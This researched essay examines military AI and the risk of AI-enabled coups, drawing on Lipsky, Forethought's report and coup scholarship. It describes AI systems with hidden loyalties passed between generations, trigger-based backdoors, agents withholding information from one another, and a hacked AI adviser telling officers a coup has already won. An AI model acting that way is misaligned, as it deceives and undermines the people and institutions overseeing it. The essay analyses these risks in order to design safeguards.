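Theo Lipsky, a US Army officer who teaches at West Point, argued in *War on the Rocks* in November 2026 that a state now has to align both its military with the constitutional order and its AI with human aims. According to an Arabic summary of the article by the Lebanese news site Lebanon24, he considers this the greatest challenge to American civil–military relations since the atomic bomb.

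Lipsky's argument is based on a resemblance between armies and AI systems. Both can do great harm to the society they serve, and both need some freedom of action to be useful. Both are also hard for outsiders to observe, so outsiders judge them largely by their performance in training. Huntington and Feaver proposed ways to manage these problems when the agents are officers. AI adds a participant that the constitution does not bind as it binds an officer, and whose reasoning may be unclear even to its users.

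He compares the US Constitution with the document that Anthropic calls Claude's constitution, which describes how the company wants its model to behave. In his view, Anthropic's document consists largely of values and principles, while the American one assigns powers and states who may decide what. The Pentagon could fill this gap in two ways:

- It could build clear operating instructions into the AI systems it uses, based on the Constitution, statutes and military policy.
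- It could work with AI companies on a separate framework of behaviour for military models and use it during training.

Lipsky sees the training framework as the more ambitious remedy because the model would learn military rules from the start, rather than just receive instructions after being trained for other purposes. Whoever administers the system can rewrite operating instructions in an afternoon, but changing trained behaviour takes more time and skill. This protects trained behaviour from a hasty commander but also makes mistakes harder to correct.

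Neither remedy works without people who understand the systems. Lipsky argues that keeping a human in the decision chain is not enough if that person cannot recognize an error, and that officers who rely too heavily on AI will lose the skills they need to check it. He wants them to learn how developers build AI, not only how to operate it. He also raises the possibility that when many AI agents work together, some may withhold information from others, and leaves open how anyone would supervise them.

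Lipsky's account covers misuse by civilian officials as well as machines that do not follow orders, so he proposes an oversight body modelled on the arrangements of 1946. That year, Congress debated whether the army should control atomic weapons, then gave control of them to a civilian commission and set up a joint committee to supervise it. Lipsky suggests a select committee of Congress or a committee drawn from several agencies, with a fixed lifetime so that it does not develop interests of its own.

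The precedent is encouraging about what Congress can do, but it fits AI imperfectly. The Atomic Energy Commission at first had physical custody of nuclear weapons, so the military could not use one unless a civilian handed it over. Nobody can hold software that way, because an installed model is easy to copy. The commission also transferred custody of most of the weapons to the armed forces during the 1950s, when presidents wanted bombs ready at short notice.

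Aligning AI with "the state" also leaves open whom it should obey when parts of the state disagree. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president and National Assembly gave soldiers contradictory instructions, and both claimed to speak for the constitution. Lipsky prefers explicit rules to general values, and such rules could settle in advance whose instructions a system follows. But Congress, the president and the Pentagon would each have reason to write them differently.

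### Refusal and AI-enabled coups

Soldiers' refusal is an unreliable protection. *Military AI* (Probasco and Jang, 2025) begins with the My Lai massacre of 16 March 1968, when American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed Vietnamese villagers. Some of the soldiers refused to fire, and a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the troops and a group of villagers, but most of the company obeyed its officers. Software that refused to attack unresisting people would have done better than that company, but if the software simply followed instructions, nobody would have had an occasion to refuse.

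*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. AI better than the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking would, the report argues, remove this dependence. It identifies three dangers.

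The simplest case is AI that is openly loyal to one leader. In one of their scenarios, a military buys robots to replace soldiers during a crisis. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief, and the developers train them to follow both the law and his orders without settling which comes first. As a result, the robots will in some circumstances carry out his illegal orders, including ones that could enable a coup, even if nobody was planning one when the robots were trained.

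AI could also have hidden loyalties. A company's chief executive could order the AI systems that do its research to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors. Some of these might pass every test and eventually run military equipment. Researchers have already trained models that behave normally until a particular signal appears. Current deception of this kind is basic and easy to discover, and inserting it takes many people's work. Both obstacles will probably shrink as AI takes over AI research.

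The last danger is that a few executives or officials might keep exclusive access to the most capable systems and use them to hack an army's robots, or to design and build new weapons in secret. This could happen even in a country that has not automated its own forces.

The paper also stresses that plotters don't need to control a whole army. A few battalions have often been enough, provided that the rest stayed in barracks.

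### Ten units, or one command key

A small calculation shows what a ruler gains by replacing people. Suppose a president needs ten units to carry out an unlawful order, and each cooperates with probability 0.8, independently of the others. All ten cooperate with probability

*0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107*

or about 11% of the time. If he needs only five units, the figure is 33%, and for two it is 64%. With an automated force and one command key, ten decisions become one. If an officer as willing as the others holds the key, the chance is 80%. If the president holds it himself, it is close to 100%.

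The weak point is the assumption that units decide independently. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh drew on interviews with participants in Ghana's coups and an analysis of coup attempts around the world to conclude that a coup is mainly a coordination problem. Most officers care less about which side wins than about being on the winning side and avoiding a battle with their own colleagues, so each tries to guess what the others will do. Plotters succeed by convincing everyone that they have already won, which is why they seize radio and television stations.

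In Spain's failed coup of 23 February 1981, civil guards took the parliament hostage, and a general in Valencia put tanks on the streets while other commanders waited. Shortly after one in the morning, King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform and said he had ordered the commanders to defend the constitution. Every officer then knew that the others had heard the same thing, and the Valencia general withdrew his tanks.

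The calculation changes a good deal once the units watch one another. Suppose there is an even chance that officers come to expect the president to succeed. If they do, each unit cooperates with probability 0.98, and if they don't, with probability 0.62. The average is still 0.8. But the chance that all ten cooperate is now

*0.5 × 0.98¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.62¹⁰ ≈ 0.41*

which is almost four times the earlier figure. Ten human units therefore give less protection than the first calculation suggests, and the benefit of automation to a would-be dictator is correspondingly smaller. He also doesn't need all ten if the reluctant ones stay out of the way.

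Singh's account suggests a different danger, that AI could manipulate what officers expect. Forethought, which also notes that coups tend to succeed by looking inevitable, describes a scenario in which nearly everyone in an army uses the same AI adviser. Plotters hack it and have it tell every officer at once that the coup has wide support and is already over. A radio broadcast can do something similar, but officers know that the plotters may control the station. They would have less reason to suspect a private answer from a system they consult every day.

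Automated units also would not change sides according to who they expected to win. In Moscow in August 1991, commanders of elite Soviet units declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Automated units would have obeyed whoever controlled them, attacking the building for the plotters or defending it for the elected government even if everyone thought the coup was winning.

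### How far the argument holds

Automated forces still need people. In the early 2010s, the US Air Force estimated that keeping one Predator drone continuously in the air over an area took about 170 people, including mechanics, pilots and the analysts who watched its video. People also have to refuel robots, replace their batteries and keep their networks running. Any of these workers could stop work, but their refusal could take effect too late. The confrontation at South Korea's National Assembly was largely over in three hours, while a mechanics' strike would take days to ground a fleet that was ready to fly.

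Such a strike would matter more to a ruler trying to stay in power. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson acknowledges that the rest of society may not cooperate after a military coup, and he cites a case in Ghana. Doctors, lawyers and other professionals there went on strike in 1977 to protest against the military ruler Ignatius Acheampong, and fellow officers removed him the next year. Forethought argues that a ruler with enough AI could replace the strikers too. AI would then have to run hospitals, ports and power stations, which is a far larger task than taking over a capital for a night.

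Current systems are also far from replacing an army. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, consider AI central to American warfighting because Central Command used Claude through the Maven system in the war with Iran, but Claude was supporting a headquarters full of officers. More generally, Jon Lindsay argues in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) that commercial AI depends on plentiful data and repeated practice, while wars are rare, confusing and unlike one another.

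Lindsay's argument applies best to fighting another army. A force sent against its own parliament knows the streets, has maps of the building and faces mostly unarmed people, so a government might be able to automate repression before it can automate war. Forethought makes no claim about present systems. All three dangers it describes depend on AI far more advanced than that of 2025, though it considered such AI plausible within five to ten years. Its argument is a reason to settle the rules early, but weak evidence of how safe any government is today.

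The most important objection is that AI could make a disobedient army obey. In September 1931, General Hayashi's troops crossed from Korea into Manchuria without the emperor's order. A force that could not move without an authenticated order would have stayed in Korea. The United States has used a simple version of this idea since the early 1960s, when it began fitting nuclear weapons in Europe with coded locks so that local commanders could not use them without authorization. Elected governments with unruly officers, such as Pakistan's, would benefit greatly from similar controls on other weapons, if they could get the army to accept them.

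Whether that would be an improvement depends on who issues the codes. The lock stops officers from moving without orders, so it would have kept Hayashi in Korea. But it would also have made it easier for Yoon to get troops to the Assembly, because it does nothing about orders that officers ought to refuse.

### Effects under different regimes

AI could give a personalist ruler the most effective coup-proofing tool yet. It could read officers' messages, track who meets whom and flag unusual troop movements, work that once took several rival security agencies. An automated guard force could replace a presidential guard without having a commander who might seize power. Creating this force would still carry the risk that De Bruin found with new counterweights, since regular officers who see it coming may attempt a coup before it is ready.

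AI could also make coup-proofing less damaging to an army's performance in war. In Talmadge's account, dictators' armies fight badly because rulers restrict training and stop units from sharing information. A ruler whose software monitored every conversation might let his officers train and talk more freely, because he would expect to hear of a plot in time to stop it. Officers would presumably learn to avoid the monitored channels, and frightened ones would fill them with praise. The ruler would also depend on the technicians who ran the software, and much the same kind of dependence led Stalin to change the head of his secret police several times.

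In a machine regime, the effect of AI depends on whether the party or its leader controls the systems. In 1957, Marshal Zhukov helped decide a contest among civilians by providing aircraft that Khrushchev needed. Had the air fleet been automated, whoever held its access codes would have controlled it. A party committee whose members held the codes jointly could still remove a leader. The members would struggle to do so if the leader alone held the codes, and the country would then have become a boss regime even if no law or office had changed. Under Weeks's theory, that would make it more likely to start conflicts.

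Officers who rule collectively have reason to distrust a single command network, because whoever ran it could shut the others out. Separate systems for the army, navy and air force would preserve the balance between them but would be less efficient. Pakistan has chosen integration, and its 2026 Act makes the Chief of Defence Forces responsible for it. If the network eventually controls weapons as well as sharing data, both his fellow officers and the prime minister will find him harder to resist.

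Democracies start with more protection, because courts, legislatures and opposition parties can object before a system enters service. But AI might give governments less reason to listen to them. Forethought compares a future government funded by taxes on AI companies to oil-rich states, which often become less accountable because they do not depend on taxing their citizens.

### Safeguards and who could enforce them

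The most direct safeguard is to train military AI to refuse unlawful orders. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues make the general case in *Law-Following AI* (2025), warning of "AI henchmen" that obey their users regardless of the law. A model can learn to refuse such orders before anyone is under pressure, and developers can test it on thousands of hypothetical orders, which no army can do with its soldiers.

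It is much less clear who should tell the model what the law is. Davidson (2026) imagines a General Rennick who commands a corps of robots through an AI system (*Hard cases for AI behavioural design*). Rennick tells the AI that foreign agents have compromised the government, and orders it to secure the Capitol and disperse protesters. A model that knows the law should refuse. In a second version, Rennick produces a memo declaring the deployment lawful from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind the executive branch. The AI finds the reasoning unsound, but does not know that the head of the office is Rennick's associate. Obeying may help a coup, but refusing would mean that software had overruled the legal office that the government designated to decide the question.

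Rules that need no legal interpretation avoid some of this difficulty. Since July 2025, South Korean law has barred troops from entering the National Assembly without the Speaker's approval. Designers could build a similar rule into a robot as a boundary on its map that it can cross only with the Speaker's code, so the robot would not have to judge whether an emergency existed. A few such boundaries around parliaments, courts and election offices would protect many of the targets that matter in a coup, but they would not stop a slow campaign of surveillance and arrests.

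In the United States, Congress would have trouble imposing such rules on every AI company. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, argues that regulating the contents of documents that encode a model's values raises free-speech problems under the First Amendment. The objection should be weaker when the government writes specifications for systems it buys for its own forces.

Dividing authority over systems protects against dangerous orders that are legal. In another of Davidson's cases, officials lawfully instruct an AI to combine control of a fully automated military into one terminal. Anyone who stole the terminal could use it as effectively as its rightful holder. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* proposes limiting how much autonomous force one person can command, requiring several people to authorize some uses, and restricting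 where systems can operate.

Requiring several keys to authorize an action helps only if the keyholders are independent of one another and of the person giving the order. American nuclear weapons crews work under a two-person rule, so no single officer can launch a missile. But the rule does not restrain the president, who can order a launch alone. A second key would restrain a president only if its holder were someone he could not dismiss, such as a legislative leader or a judge.

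Buying from several suppliers reduces the chance that one company's hidden loyalty, or one flaw, affects every weapon. But it also makes each supplier easier to replace, so a company's refusal restrains the government less. Forethought hoped that terms of service would be a lasting safeguard, since a government cannot rewrite them by itself. The Pentagon did not have to rewrite Anthropic's terms, because OpenAI signed an agreement the same day. *America's First War in Age of LLMs Exposes Myth of AI Alignment* (Salvaggio, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that officers consulted Claude on targeting within hours of Trump's ban on Anthropic.

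Auditors could look for hidden loyalties by examining a model's internal workings, its training data and the code that produced it. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) notes that a model an enemy has tampered with may behave much like one that has picked up unintended aims in training, and that many of the same tools apply to both. Auditors could therefore use these tools without knowing in advance which problem they were looking for. But the tools are immature, and CNAS warns that unintended aims may get worse as systems become more capable.

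Forethought limits its analysis of safeguards to democracies. In other regimes, someone would still need the power to enforce each safeguard against the people it is meant to restrain.

| Safeguard | Machine | Boss regime | Army-dominated state |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that refuses unlawful orders | The party leadership, which also makes the law | Only the boss, who can change the law or the model | The army, for its own systems |
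| Divided authority | A party committee, if the leader does not choose its members | Nobody, because the boss appoints every keyholder | Rival services, against one another |
| Several suppliers | The party, which also controls the suppliers | The boss, to protect himself from any one supplier | The army, as the buyer |
| Independent audit | Party inspectors, against anyone below the leader | The boss's agents, looking for disloyalty to him | Military engineers, unless civilians gain access |

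Dictators would have good reasons to adopt some of these measures. Hidden loyalties threaten a boss more than almost anyone, because a model that secretly served his security chief could remove him. He would probably pay for thorough audits and several suppliers, but the auditors would certify that the weapons obeyed him and nobody else. Forethought treats open loyalty to one leader as a separate danger and wants to prevent it by dividing control of the weapons, which a boss has no reason to do.

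Military AI could enforce more of these rules, because regime insiders want protection from a leader who might turn on them. They would have to set this up while they could still outvote him. In China, Xi Jinping already chairs the Central Military Commission, which would control the AI, and the party's inspectors have removed most of the commission's other members.

In an army-dominated state, civilians might achieve more by first seeking access to military records than by first seeking prohibitions. Pakistan's parliament could require the armed forces to give a civilian auditor the logs of armed drones, which would help settle disputes such as the one over the children killed in Mir Ali. The auditor would still depend on the Chief of Defence Forces for the logs, and neither parliament nor the prime minister could easily dismiss the chief for withholding them.
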